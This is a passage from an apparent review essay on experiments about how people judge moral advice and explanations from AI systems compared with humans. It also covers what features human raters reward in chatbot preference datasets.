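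People object less when a machine only gives advice. Bigman and Gray asked 100 participants who should decide about the child's surgery. Four chose the computer alone, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer. Participants were also more willing to choose the computer when it performed better and they could compare it directly with the doctor. When both had the same success rate, 7 percent chose the computer over the doctor, but 72 percent chose the computer when its success rate was 95 percent and the doctor's was 75 percent. When participants read about only one of them, a higher success rate made no detectable difference.

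### Expecting a machine to count lives

The penalty for AI in Study 2 could be smaller because people hold machines to different moral rules. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) ran two online experiments with 316 participants, comparing judgments of humans and robots in a trolley dilemma set in a coal mine. Participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and blamed the robot more when it did not. They blamed the human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing, even though they generally considered the sacrifice permissible.

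Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* found the same asymmetry in three further studies. The early experiments all had American participants, but Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz's *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* reports similar patterns of blame for robots in the United States and Japan.

These findings suggest that the moral meaning of a decision can depend on who or what makes it. People may wonder what kind of man could recommend killing one person to save four, but think that a machine recommending the same thing is doing what machines are made to do. If so, they would treat the recommendation as weaker evidence of bad character in a machine than in a man, even though they start out trusting the machine less.

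This explanation has limits. Blaming a robot for what it does in a mine is different from trusting its advice, and most people accept diverting a trolley but not smothering a baby. People also don't want robots to consider only the number of lives saved. In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, a series of eight experiments with 3,752 participants, people judged a robot more favorably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident. The robot in these experiments had to rescue someone.

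Myers and Everett found signs of the same expectation. In Study 2, participants rated non-utilitarian advice as more surprising when it came from an AI, and utilitarian advice as more surprising when it came from a human. They also trusted surprising advice less, especially when it was utilitarian. This could help explain why endorsing instrumental harm counted against human advisors more than AI ones. But participants rated their surprise after reading the advice, so some may have called it surprising because they disliked it.

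### Consistent advisors and erratic ones

In Studies 3a and 3b, Myers and Everett reversed the procedure. They showed participants several advisors' answers without saying which advisor was an AI, and later asked them to guess.

Study 3b, the larger of the two, had 377 participants. In its main dilemma, an armed man has planted explosives in the office where James works, and will call off the explosion only if James kills a colleague at random. Killing one would save five others. In one variation, James becomes Julie, which should make no moral difference. In another, about 1,000 people will die instead of five, which might. Four advisors said whether to kill the colleague:

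| Advisor | James, to save 5 | Julie, to save 5 | James, to save 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | No | No | No |
| Always utilitarian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Responds to the numbers | No | No | Yes |
| Erratic | No | Yes | No |

Participants put the most trust in the advisor who always refused and the least in the erratic one. They did not yet know that any advisor might be an AI, so these ratings don't measure distrust of machines. The researchers then told them that at least one advisor was based on AI. Almost half (48.5 percent) picked the consistent utilitarian as the most likely AI, and 38.2 percent picked the consistent refuser as the most likely human. Random guessing would have given each advisor about 25 percent.

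Study 3a, with 189 participants, used the crying baby dilemma and had no consistently utilitarian advisor. The irrelevant change was smothering the baby with a pillow instead of a hand, and the relevant one was saving 100 people instead of five. Participants again trusted the consistent refuser most and thought the erratic advisor was most likely to be the AI. But most of them opposed smothering the baby even to save 100 people, so the advisor who changed its answer when more lives could be saved may have seemed mistaken rather than sensible. Myers and Everett switched to the bomb dilemma in Study 3b because opinions about it were more evenly divided.

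They conclude that people trust consistent advisors more, even compared with advisors who change their answers for good reasons. The consistent refuser did receive more trust than the advisor who responded to the numbers, but the consistent utilitarian did not receive significantly more (p = .125). The evidence that people distrust arbitrary changes is stronger than the evidence that they value consistency in itself. A chatbot whose answer changes when James becomes Julie could therefore lose raters' trust, whatever its tone.

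Myers and Everett suggest that people may dislike machines that make moral decisions partly because they expect them to be consistently utilitarian. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* puts it more strongly: people expect AI to be more utilitarian, "but also trust it less for doing so." The experiments don't establish that the expectation causes the distrust. Participants trusted the AI less than the human even when it refused to endorse a killing. They might have expected colder advice later. This would fit the finding that, in the first two studies, people who agreed with an AI's advice still expected more future disagreement than people who agreed with a human's. But they could equally have thought the machine reached the right answer by luck. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change what people expect of an AI before it gives any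 advice.

### Does a more intelligent AI seem more moral?

In nine studies with 3,895 British participants, Myers and Everett's *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026) found that people expected a more intelligent machine to be more moral. If people thought that reasoning ability crowds out moral concern, they should have expected it to be less moral.

In several of the studies, participants read about a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI, whose intelligence experts had rated as either extremely high or very low. In other versions, a scientific breakthrough quickly turned an unintelligent Tom or OmegaAI into a superhumanly intelligent one. Participants rated a more intelligent Tom or OmegaAI as more moral. In the breakthrough versions, the effect was larger for the AI.

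Myers and Everett asked separate questions about moral competence and moral motivation, because "moral" might have meant only that the AI would know more about right and wrong. The competence questions covered understanding moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining moral judgments. The motivation questions covered concern about harm, helpfulness and fairness. Myers and Everett also told participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were.

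After the breakthrough, ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points on a seven-point scale for both Tom and OmegaAI. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.8 for OmegaAI. Participants trusted OmegaAI much more than before, but their trust in Tom did not change significantly.

The researchers consider this inference risky. According to the orthogonality thesis, a position in AI safety research, a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so intelligence alone is no evidence of good intentions. More capable AI models do tend to match human moral judgments better, but Myers and Everett attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. Someone who attributes it to intelligence could badly misjudge a capable model that had no such training.

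In a pilot study described in the supplement to *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, participants did not expect even a highly intelligent AI to be more moral than the human comparison. In some versions of the main studies, greater intelligence also made the AI seem more dangerous. Participants learned that OmegaAI was good at solving problems but never saw it discuss a moral choice, so the studies tested reactions to intelligence rather than to a detached manner. Still, the paper's findings make it harder to claim that people treat reasoning ability in a machine as a sign of moral deficiency. Raters could even favor a carefully reasoned answer because they associate it with intelligence, provided that its recommendation didn't put them off.

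### When warmth helps and when it doesn't

Myers and Everett kept the tone constant. Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao varied a chatbot's conversational style as well as its verdict in *Not warm or cold, but appropriate*, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, describes the experiment, which had 447 participants in China and worked as follows:

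1. Participants chatted with a custom-built chatbot about personal stress for 20 turns, or about six minutes. The warm version was supportive and used emojis. The competent version was formal, logical and efficient.
2. They read a moral dilemma. In the low-severity version, someone could be harmed but nobody would die. In the high-severity version, lives were at stake.
3. The chatbot gave a pre-written answer, which either accepted a smaller harm to prevent a larger one or refused to cause harm.
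4. Participants rated the chatbot's capacity for deliberate moral choice, its capacity for moral emotions such as concern and sympathy, and its trustworthiness.

The chatbot's style, warm or competent, had little effect by itself on how capable participants thought it was of making moral choices or feeling moral emotions, but the effect varied with the stakes. In low-severity dilemmas, participants tended to see the warm chatbot as more trustworthy and more capable of moral emotion. In life-and-death dilemmas, they saw the competent chatbot as more capable of both moral choice and moral emotion, particularly when it gave the utilitarian answer.

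Zhang's participants also attributed slightly more moral emotion to the chatbot when it accepted harm to one person in order to save more. Zhang suggests that they may have understood this as concern for the people it would save. By contrast, Rom's American participants thought Brad was much less emotional when he accepted the killing.

If this pattern is reliable, raters might prefer a sympathetic reply about a broken promise and a sober one about allocating ventilators. A developer who averaged their ratings across both kinds of question could find no overall preference for either style and wrongly conclude that tone doesn't matter.

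But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of detached moral reasoning. The chatbot established its style during a conversation about stress, before the dilemma came up, and Dolan doesn't report whether the pre-written moral answers also differed in tone. Participants may have been judging whether a personality they already knew suited the situation. The styles also differed in several ways at once. Someone who has just exchanged emojis with a chatbot may not want its advice about who should die, even if they would welcome a compassionate answer without emojis.

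There were also only about 56 people for each combination of the two styles, two verdicts and two levels of severity, so a result that depends on all three factors is fairly uncertain. Dolan doesn't give the effect sizes either. But Zhang and Zhao measured trustworthiness in more detail than Myers and Everett did, asking separately about the chatbot's competence, benevolence and integrity.

Culture might explain why the Chinese participants saw concern in a utilitarian answer while the British participants distrusted one. The Chinese sample was mostly young, urban and well educated, and people elsewhere may expect different things of chatbots. But Jin and Peng's Chinese students also thought less of a man who accepted harm, so Chinese participants don't always view such verdicts favorably. Jin and Peng asked about a man and Zhang and Zhao about a chatbot, which could explain the different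 results. The dilemmas or the questions could also explain them, since seeming to have moral emotions is different from being trustworthy. Researchers could settle this by giving British and Chinese participants the same dilemmas, advisors and rating scales.

Future studies would also need to let people talk to the advisor. Myers and Everett's participants read a recommendation and one sentence of justification, and Zhang and Zhao's chatbot gave a scripted answer to the dilemma. Someone using a real chatbot can ask whether it has considered the baby's mother, or what it would say if only one other person were hiding in the cellar. Its replies might remove or confirm the suspicion that the first answer created, depending on how thoughtfully they address the question.

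## Rating moral explanations without knowing who wrote them

Myers and Everett told most of their participants whether advice came from a person or a machine. Other experiments are closer to ordinary preference rating because participants judge moral explanations before learning that a machine wrote half of them. These participants have usually rated the machine's explanations at least as highly as the human ones.

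### GPT-4 against philosophy students

A computer passes the Turing test if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. In 2000, the philosopher Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version of the test. They also proposed a comparative version, which a computer passes if judges find its answers at least as moral as the person's. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues tried simplified forms of both versions, in which the judges read short passages and couldn't ask questions.

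The researchers first asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain why ten acts were or were not wrong. Five were harmful, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five only broke a social convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Two raters chose the best student answer about each act. GPT-4 answered once for each act, in at most 600 characters. The researchers corrected the grammar of both sets of answers and removed phrases such as "In my opinion", which began almost all of GPT-4's answers.

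Next, 286 American adults read the ten pairs side by side. For each pair they answered ten questions, such as which writer was more virtuous, by choosing one passage or saying they had no preference. The researchers had not mentioned a computer, and when they asked afterward who had written the passages, only seven participants suggested an AI.

| Which answer or writer seemed more... | GPT-4's average lead, out of ten pairs |
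|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.96 |
| Rational | 2.40 |
| Agreeable to the participant's own view | 2.10 |
| Trustworthy | 1.54 |
| Virtuous | 1.17 |
| Fair | 1.12 |
| Like a better person | 1.08 |
| Compassionate | No significant difference |
| Emotional | No significant difference |

The lead is the number of pairs in which a participant chose GPT-4 minus the number in which they chose the student. Someone who picked GPT-4 as more intelligent in five pairs, the student in two and neither in three would give GPT-4 a lead of three. On virtue, GPT-4's lead was only about one pair. Aharoni and colleagues report a large overall effect (r = 0.64), but that figure mainly reflects how consistently participants favored GPT-4, and most did not favor it by much.

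The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. On average, participants chose correctly about 71 percent of the time, ranging from 58 percent for a case of arson to 82 percent for one about trying on a shirt in a store. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the one that required its answers to be indistinguishable from a person's. Participants most often said they had recognized the computer's answers by their word choice and length.

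Participants rated GPT-4 above the students on virtue and trustworthiness, although they also found it clearly more rational. If people saw rational writers as morally deficient, it should have scored lower. But before participants knew a computer was involved, they saw no overall difference in compassion or emotion. Their individual scores varied widely, so some evidently found GPT-4 more compassionate and others the students. The test therefore provides little evidence about how people would judge an answer that seemed less caring than its rival.

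Opinions about emotion seemed to change after the reveal. When participants explained how they had spotted the computer, 68 percent said at least once that its answer was more rational or less emotional. They may have noticed a real difference that the earlier question missed, or they may have started to see one because they expected it of a computer.

Aharoni and colleagues compare GPT-4 to psychopaths, who are said to "know the words but not the music", because it scored well on intelligence and rationality but not on emotion or compassion. The comparison is unfair because the students scored no better on compassion. The students wrote short explanations of why something was wrong, and people may not show much feeling in such passages.

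None of the ten acts was a sacrificial dilemma. Condemning an armed robbery doesn't require weighing one life against another, so participants had no reason to suspect that GPT-4 would be willing to harm people for the greater good.

### Better wording or better reasons?

In the robbery pair, the student wrote that the act was wrong "because he hurt an innocent man", and added that the victim was "hard-working". GPT-4 wrote that the robber had violated the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy" and that buying drugs with the money would feed a cycle of addiction. GPT-4's answer sounds more formal and appeals to rights, which the student doesn't mention. The student seems to have made up the detail about hard work. A participant who preferred GPT-4's answer might have been responding to any of these differences.

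In a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, Warren, Nichols and colleagues (2025) attributed the preference to style. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) write in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* that this research suggests specialized language and "advanced psycholinguistic features" can lead people to see a machine as morally superior. Psycholinguistic features are measurable properties of words and sentences that affect how people read them, such as how common or abstract a word is.

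This objection weakens any claim that GPT-4 reasoned better about morality than the students. But like the original result, it suggests that raters don't punish detached reasoning. If formal, specialized wording made GPT-4 seem more virtuous and trustworthy, then an analytic manner helped it. The concern about bias would then be that raters are too impressed by such language, at least when they already accept the verdict.

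The ten original pairs can't show how much of GPT-4's lead came from style. Its answers differed from the students' in vocabulary, reasons and length (they were about a quarter longer), and participants always saw these differences together. To separate them, researchers would need to write a stronger and a weaker argument, each in both plain and specialized language. If participants preferred the specialized version of each argument equally, style would explain their preference. If they preferred the stronger argument in either style, quality would matter too.

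Aharoni and colleagues had already acknowledged that style and content can be hard to separate, since readers use word choice to work out what a passage means. Aharoni and a co-author, Eddy Nahmias, also published an answer to Warren and colleagues' reply. Liew and colleagues cite both papers to support the point that sophisticated wording and structure may affect how intelligent a model seems, so the remaining dispute may be mostly about the size of that effect.

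Liew and colleagues' own survey suggests that seeing a chatbot as intelligent could lead people to see it as more moral. They asked 758 people to imagine consulting a chatbot about moral dilemmas that young adults face. Those who saw such chatbots as more intelligent or more likeable also tended to see them as more moral. But participants didn't talk to a chatbot as part of the study, and each answered all the questions in one survey, so someone with a generally good opinion of AI might simply have given high ratings throughout.

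### An expert as the opponent

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) tested a model against a stronger rival than first-year students in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. The rival was Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. The Decoder covered the research in *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

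In the first of two studies, people rated a GPT model's explanations as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than explanations by ordinary people, though the differences were small. In the second, 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

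The preprint's title said that GPT-4o "outperforms" the expert. The published title says that it "rivals" him in "perceived" expertise, which better describes what ratings can establish. The 900 participants were recruited online and might not notice a subtle mistake in an ethical argument. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus advised caution about studies of AI's ethical abilities, given how difficult the column's dilemmas are.

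Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, addressed several weaknesses of this comparison. GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns that Dillion and colleagues used, so Meincke and colleagues chose 20 columns published after the release of their model, GPT-4. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, which should have made the styles more alike. Besides 100 people recruited online, their pilot study included 69 business students and 17 respondents from a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics.

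Some participants rated single pieces of advice for usefulness without knowing the source. They rated GPT-4's advice and Appiah's about equally useful (d = 0.08, not significant). Other participants read both pieces of advice on the same dilemma and chose the more useful one.

| Who was choosing | Chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's |
|---|---|
| People recruited online | 59.6% |
| Ethics experts | 55.5% (not significant) |
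| Business students | 51.3% (not significant) |
| All participants | 57% |

Only 11 experts made these choices, so their result is imprecise. It gives no sign that people who know more about ethics notice flaws in GPT-4's advice that others miss, but a sample this small could easily fail to show a moderate preference in either direction.

GPT-4's advantage was slight here, as we would expect if its style had helped it against the students. But Appiah is also a much stronger opponent than the students, so we can't attribute the smaller advantage to the matched style. Meincke and colleagues say that participants judged the substance of the advice and its delivery together.

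These comparisons also leave some doubt about whether people liked GPT's advice for its reasoning, its sympathy or both. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) summarize earlier studies, including Dillion and colleagues', as showing that people found ChatGPT's responses to social situations more balanced and more empathetic than human advice. If so, we can't tell whether people would have accepted the same reasoning without the empathy. Dillion and colleagues' ratings of thoughtfulness and trustworthiness don't resolve this, because a reader could call either a well-reasoned answer or a sympathetic one thoughtful.

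### What changes when people suspect a machine

In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues showed 642 people some of the same dilemmas. One group chose between a human expert and an AI such as ChatGPT without reading any advice, and picked the AI for 27.4 percent of the dilemmas. A second group read both pieces of advice with their sources labelled and picked GPT-4's as more useful 46.8 percent of the time. A third group read the same advice without labels and picked GPT-4's 53.7 percent of the time.

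The first group answered a different question from the other two, and the source a person would like to consult may not be the one whose advice they later find more useful. The effect of the labels is clearer because the second and third groups read the same texts and answered the same question. The labels lowered GPT-4's score by about seven percentage points.

That loss may come as much from respect for the expert as from distrust of the machine. Participants also rated each piece of advice on a seven-point scale. The researchers' estimates imply that labels raised the rating of Appiah's advice by about 0.24 points and lowered GPT-4's by about 0.15, though the drop was not statistically significant.

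Garcia and colleagues left the sources unlabelled but told participants that AI had written some of the answers. They used 60 scenarios of three types:

- everyday choices with no moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer
- impersonal moral dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway boxcar
- personal moral dilemmas, such as pushing someone off a footbridge

Thirty people and two versions of GPT-3.5 (davinci-002 and davinci-003) gave yes-or-no verdicts with short justifications. New participants then read about 46 of these answers each. They guessed whether a person or an AI had written each answer, for a small bonus if correct, and said whether they agreed with its verdict and with its justification. They guessed correctly 64 percent of the time when the AI answers came from davinci-002 and 71 percent when they came from davinci-003.

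| Scenario | Agreed more with, by true author | Agreed more with, by guessed author |
|---|---|---|
| No moral stakes | People (d = 0.58) | People (d = 0.67) |
| Impersonal dilemma | No significant difference | People (d = 0.31) |
| Personal dilemma | AI (d = 0.49) | People (d = 0.50) |

In personal dilemmas, participants agreed more with answers that an AI had really written, but less with answers they thought an AI had written. Garcia and colleagues interpret the lower agreement as a bias against AI, possibly because people favor members of their own group.

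But participants made their own guesses about who wrote the answers, so their opinions of the answers could also have influenced their guesses. Someone who finds an answer repellent may conclude that no human could have written it. Meincke and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that beliefs about the source affect ratings, because it randomly assigned participants to see the labels or not, though the effect was fairly small.

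Raters may also have preferred AI in personal dilemmas simply because they agreed with its verdicts. Most people oppose the harmful actions in these dilemmas, and davinci-003 endorsed them less often than people did. Garcia and colleagues averaged agreement with the verdict and agreement with the justification, so davinci-003 could have scored higher because of its verdicts even if raters found its justifications no better. The preference was significant for davinci-003 but not for davinci-002.

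### Words about saving lives

Garcia and colleagues also found that participants were more likely to suspect an AI had written an answer if it was longer, had no typos or avoided "I". These features didn't reliably predict whether participants agreed with the answer, which is some evidence that polish alone doesn't persuade people. But the researchers didn't test specialized vocabulary in the same way, so the result doesn't contradict Warren and colleagues.

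A further 77 participants read "humanized" versions of davinci-002's answers, which GPT-3.5 had rewritten as one or two short, simple sentences with occasional spelling mistakes. Participants now identified the AI less than 60 percent of the time, and they no longer leaned toward its answers in personal dilemmas. Garcia and colleagues infer that linguistic quality probably affects how acceptable a moral judgment seems. It may, but shortening an explanation to under 120 characters can also remove some of its reasons, and the original davinci-002 answers had no significant advantage to begin with.

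The researchers trained a statistical model to predict participants' responses from the words in the text. Words such as "additionally" and "reason" helped predict that participants would suspect an AI had written the text. Words such as "lives", "save" and "deaths" predicted that they would disagree, while "murder" predicted agreement.

This looks like the most direct sign in these studies that people dislike calculating language, but participants may have been reacting to a verdict they opposed. Someone who writes about how many lives an action would save has often endorsed killing somebody, and someone who writes "murder" has usually refused. Garcia and colleagues didn't classify the answers as utilitarian or deontological, which leaves this possibility open. The words were also most common in personal dilemmas, where both people and models endorsed the proposed action least.

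Participants seem to have associated talk of costs and benefits with machines, although neither model was more utilitarian overall than the people in the study. Even in the humanized answers, where length no longer revealed the AI, words such as "save" and "sacrificing" made participants suspect that an AI had written them. A person who writes this way could therefore be mistaken for a chatbot.

### How close this is to rating chatbot answers

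Aharoni and colleagues asked participants to choose between two answers without labeling the source of either, which is very similar to what raters do when they produce preference data. Leaving out the labels mostly removes the effect of the general distrust of AI that Myers and Everett found, so the choices show what people think of the text.

However, a rater usually chooses between two AI answers. Both are likely to be fluent and free of typos, so the features that distinguished GPT-4 from a student may not distinguish them from each other. GPT-4's success against students shows that its manner was no great handicap, but these studies didn't test whether raters would prefer a detached GPT-4 answer to a sympathetic one with the same verdict and reasons.

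Nearly all of Aharoni and colleagues' participants thought they were judging people when they decided which writer was more virtuous. People who rate AI responses know they are judging a machine, so they might react differently to a flat sentence.

The form of the question could also matter. Raters often give one overall preference, but Aharoni and colleagues asked about each quality separately. GPT-4's lead was more than twice as large for intelligence as for virtue, so a rater asked only which answer is better might choose the one that seems more intelligent without forming much of an opinion about the writer's morals.

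All of these results come from old models. Even the 2026 papers by Garcia and colleagues and by Meincke and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Dillion and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which is also well behind current systems. Garcia and colleagues call their findings a snapshot and say researchers need to repeat the tests on newer models. They expect the preference for answers that seem human to last longest, because they think it depends on how people see AI as a group. The preference for the AI's actual answers could grow as models argue better, or shrink as readers become familiar with how chatbots write.

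## What raters reward in preference data

Distrust of detached reasoning can reach a chatbot through preference data only if raters sometimes reject detached answers because of their style. Researchers have mostly looked for such effects indirectly, by checking which features the preferred answers share.

### Reasoning, compassion and personal stories

*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 7,960 English conversations from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,394 people from 74 countries talked with 21 language models. Participants could talk about anything, something that reflected their values, or something they considered controversial. After their first message, they saw two to four answers and rated each on a 100-point slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The model with the highest rating then continued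 the conversation.

To measure style, the researchers used Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates how likely a text is to have a given attribute. Compassion, for example, means showing concern or support for someone's feelings. Reasoning means making specific or well-argued points without disrespect, and nuance means including several points of view. Scores for reasoning and nuance were so closely correlated that the researchers combined them.

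They then used regression to estimate how much each attribute matters when the others stay the same. One set of regressions predicted which answer a participant would rate highest, and another predicted the rating itself. The table shows how these predictions change when an attribute's score rises by ten points out of 100. "Unclear" means the evidence fell short of the researchers' strict threshold.

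| Attribute of the answer | Odds of being rated highest | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and nuance | +10.9% | +12.9% |
| Curiosity | +3.3% | −1.6% |
| Compassion | −1.0% (unclear) | +1.8% |
| Respect | −0.9% (unclear) | −0.6% (unclear) |
| Shared interests or outlook | +1.3% (unclear) | −0.2% (unclear) |
| Personal story | −4.3% | −6.3% |
| Toxicity | +7.6% | −6.4% |

These percentages follow from the published coefficients. Kyrychenko and colleagues report 18 percent for reasoning and nuance, instead of 11, because they divided the effect of moving from zero to 100 by ten. The effects of ten-point steps compound, so dividing by ten overstates the effect of a single step.

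Participants valued reasoning most in controversial conversations, where moral disagreement was most likely. A ten-point rise in an answer's reasoning score increased its odds of being rated highest by about 16 percent in these conversations, compared with 8 percent in open-ended ones. Respectful language was associated with slightly lower ratings in controversial conversations, perhaps because participants wanted an answer more than an acknowledgment of their opinion.

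Compassion raised ratings slightly but did not make an answer more likely to be a participant's top choice. This could happen if several models respond sympathetically to the same upset user, who then rates all of them well. A developer who trained only on top choices would miss this effect on ratings. Toxic answers got lower ratings on average but were more likely to be the top choice. People who wrote toxic messages also rated toxic answers more favorably than other people did.

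None of this suggests that raters object to reasoning. But an answer can score highly on both reasoning and compassion, so a preference for reasoning isn't a preference for detachment. The researchers also didn't control for length, and a longer answer has more room for arguments and points of view. The low ratings for personal stories are hard to interpret too, because a chatbot that talks about its childhood is making it up, and a rater could dislike that without objecting to warmth.

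### Differences between raters

Participants who thought it important for an AI to reflect their own values rewarded reasoning less and curiosity more than others did. White participants rewarded reasoning more than non-white participants. These gaps were about a quarter the size of the overall effect, so every group probably still preferred well-reasoned answers. People under 45 rated toxic answers and personal stories lower than older people did. How much participants rewarded compassion or respect did not clearly differ by age, gender, ethnicity or views on AI values.

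A rater's own empathy may matter more. *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) reanalyzed more than 1,300 choices between AI answers to personal dilemmas, such as what to do when a relative asks for money and you are short yourself. The raters had filled in a questionnaire about cognitive empathy (understanding what other people feel) and affective empathy (sharing those feelings). Wang and colleagues divided them into high and low scorers and ranked nine models separately for each group.

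Claude 3 Opus came first overall. Raters with high empathy placed Llama 3 70B in their top two, although it came fifth overall, while raters with low empathy placed Qwen1.5 110B first or second. Qwen used relatively many reasoning words, such as "think" and "because", so the result seems to fit the idea that empathetic people dislike analytic answers.

Llama 3 70B used the fewest emotion words of all nine models, yet raters described it as emotionally intelligent in 82 percent of its evaluations, compared with 58 percent for Qwen1.5 110B. In one answer, Llama acknowledged that a student whose contribution to a presentation had been dismissed had every right to feel upset, and only then offered advice. Researchers who measure tone by counting words like "happy" and "sad" can easily miss that sort of concern and could classify a sympathetic answer as detached.

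The link with empathy is also less consistent than it first appears. Raters with low cognitive empathy placed Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral in their top three, but raters with low affective empathy placed both near the bottom. Wang and colleagues write that British raters were more empathetic than American ones, but their table shows the opposite. If the table is right, the comparison between countries contradicts the main pattern, because British raters ranked Llama 3 70B higher and Qwen1.5 110B lower than Americans did. There were only 26 Americans, and some groups made too few comparisons for a complete ranking.

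The nine models also differed in their advice, how they organized it and how well they understood the problem. The rankings are therefore better evidence that the choice of raters affects which model wins than that empathetic raters rate a detached style lower.

### Finding features without choosing them first

Researchers who decide in advance to measure compassion or reasoning may overlook whatever raters actually cared about. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, instead used an automatic method to find features in seven preference datasets. It works as follows:

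1. Convert both answers in a pair into embeddings, which are lists of 1,536 numbers that represent a text's meaning. Subtract one list from the other to represent how the answers differ.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each difference from a few reusable features. It has 32 features for each dataset and uses about four of them per pair.
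3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong and ask it to name what distinguishes the answers. Test the name by having another model apply it to 300 other pairs, and drop the feature if the results don't match.
4. Use regression to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for the difference in word count.

The datasets include PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models. In the Reddit dataset, forum users wrote the answers and upvotes determined which answer counted as preferred. Movva and colleagues tried to remove questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, so that differences in taste and values would be easier to see.

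The named features captured about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, but only 30 percent in HH-RLHF, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. In another dataset, Community Alignment, raters sometimes explained their choices in writing. About 60 percent of those explanations matched at least one feature the method found in the pair of responses, compared with 33 percent when features were chosen at random.

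The next three tables list the features closest to emotion, formality, analysis and moral stance. Each number is the percentage-point change in an answer's probability of winning when it has more of the feature than its rival. Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance, especially in Chatbot Arena, where only 7 of 22 features significantly predicted raters' choices, compared with 29 of 31 in Community Alignment.

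| Dataset | Emotion and support | Change |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Avoided expressing emotions or moral judgments | −5 |
| HH-RLHF | Offered affirmation or good wishes | 0 |
| HH-RLHF | Gave real advice instead of brief, enthusiastic affirmation | +6 |
| PRISM | Offered general emotional support instead of practical advice | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Focused on emotions, empathy and mental well-being | −5 |
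| Community Alignment | Emphasized growth, resilience and community support | −7 |
| Community Alignment | Put well-being, mindfulness and relaxation first | −10 |
| Community Alignment | Suggested practical steps instead of changes in mindset | +17 |
| Reddit | Offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Judged the user's behavior in emotionally charged language | +2 |

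Emotional support made responses more likely to be preferred in PRISM and on Reddit but less likely in Community Alignment. People there often asked for advice on tasks such as booking flights to the Italian Riviera or planning a bike tour, where sympathy isn't much use. A focus on emotions and empathy was also among the features whose effect varied least between Community Alignment raters, who disagreed most about whether an answer should use paragraphs or lists.

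In HH-RLHF, answers that avoided emotions or moral judgments lost slightly more often, which is the closest result to a penalty for detachment. But because that feature combines emotion with moral judgment, raters may have only wanted the assistant to say that something was wrong, which it could do in a flat tone.

| Dataset | Formality and analysis | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Left out pleasantries and went straight to the content | +5 |
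| Chatbot Arena | Stuck to the task, without commentary or small talk | −6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Said it was an AI without experiences or opinions | −3 |
| HH-RLHF | Kept a neutral tone without profanity | +14 |
| HH-RLHF | Gave guidance instead of personal opinions or experiences | −3 |
| PRISM | Kept a neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 |
| PRISM | Kept an impersonal tone without first-person opinions | +5 |
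| PRISM | Shared experiences or opinions in the first person | +2 |
| PRISM | Gave impersonal, practical advice without anecdotes | −6 |
| PRISM | Kept an informational tone without personal opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Used impersonal, analytical descriptions | −9 |
| Reddit | Used slang or informal language | +7 |
| Reddit | Gave general advice instead of personal anecdotes | +7 |
| Reddit | Told a joke instead of giving detailed guidance | +3 |
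| Reddit | Dismissed the question with a quip | −3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Used a formal, impersonal, bureaucratic tone | +5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Wrote a reflective essay instead of a concise answer | +10 |
| Tulu 3 | Kept a serious tone without humor | −12 |
| Tulu 3 | Wrote something creative instead of analysis | −8 |

In Community Alignment, impersonal and analytical answers were nine points less likely to win, but this is weak evidence that raters dislike detachment. The feature includes product comparisons as well as any cold moral reasoning. It was especially strong in an answer comparing two design programs, Figma and Sketch, which the rater liked for making clear which computers Sketch runs on. Emotional answers in the same dataset also tended to lose.

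Two features in PRISM have nearly identical names, both describing a neutral tone without personal opinions, but one is associated with answers raters preferred and the other with answers they rejected. A short name can't describe everything that activates a feature, and one of these may include more answers that evaded the question. Movva and colleagues recommend reading the underlying examples before drawing conclusions.

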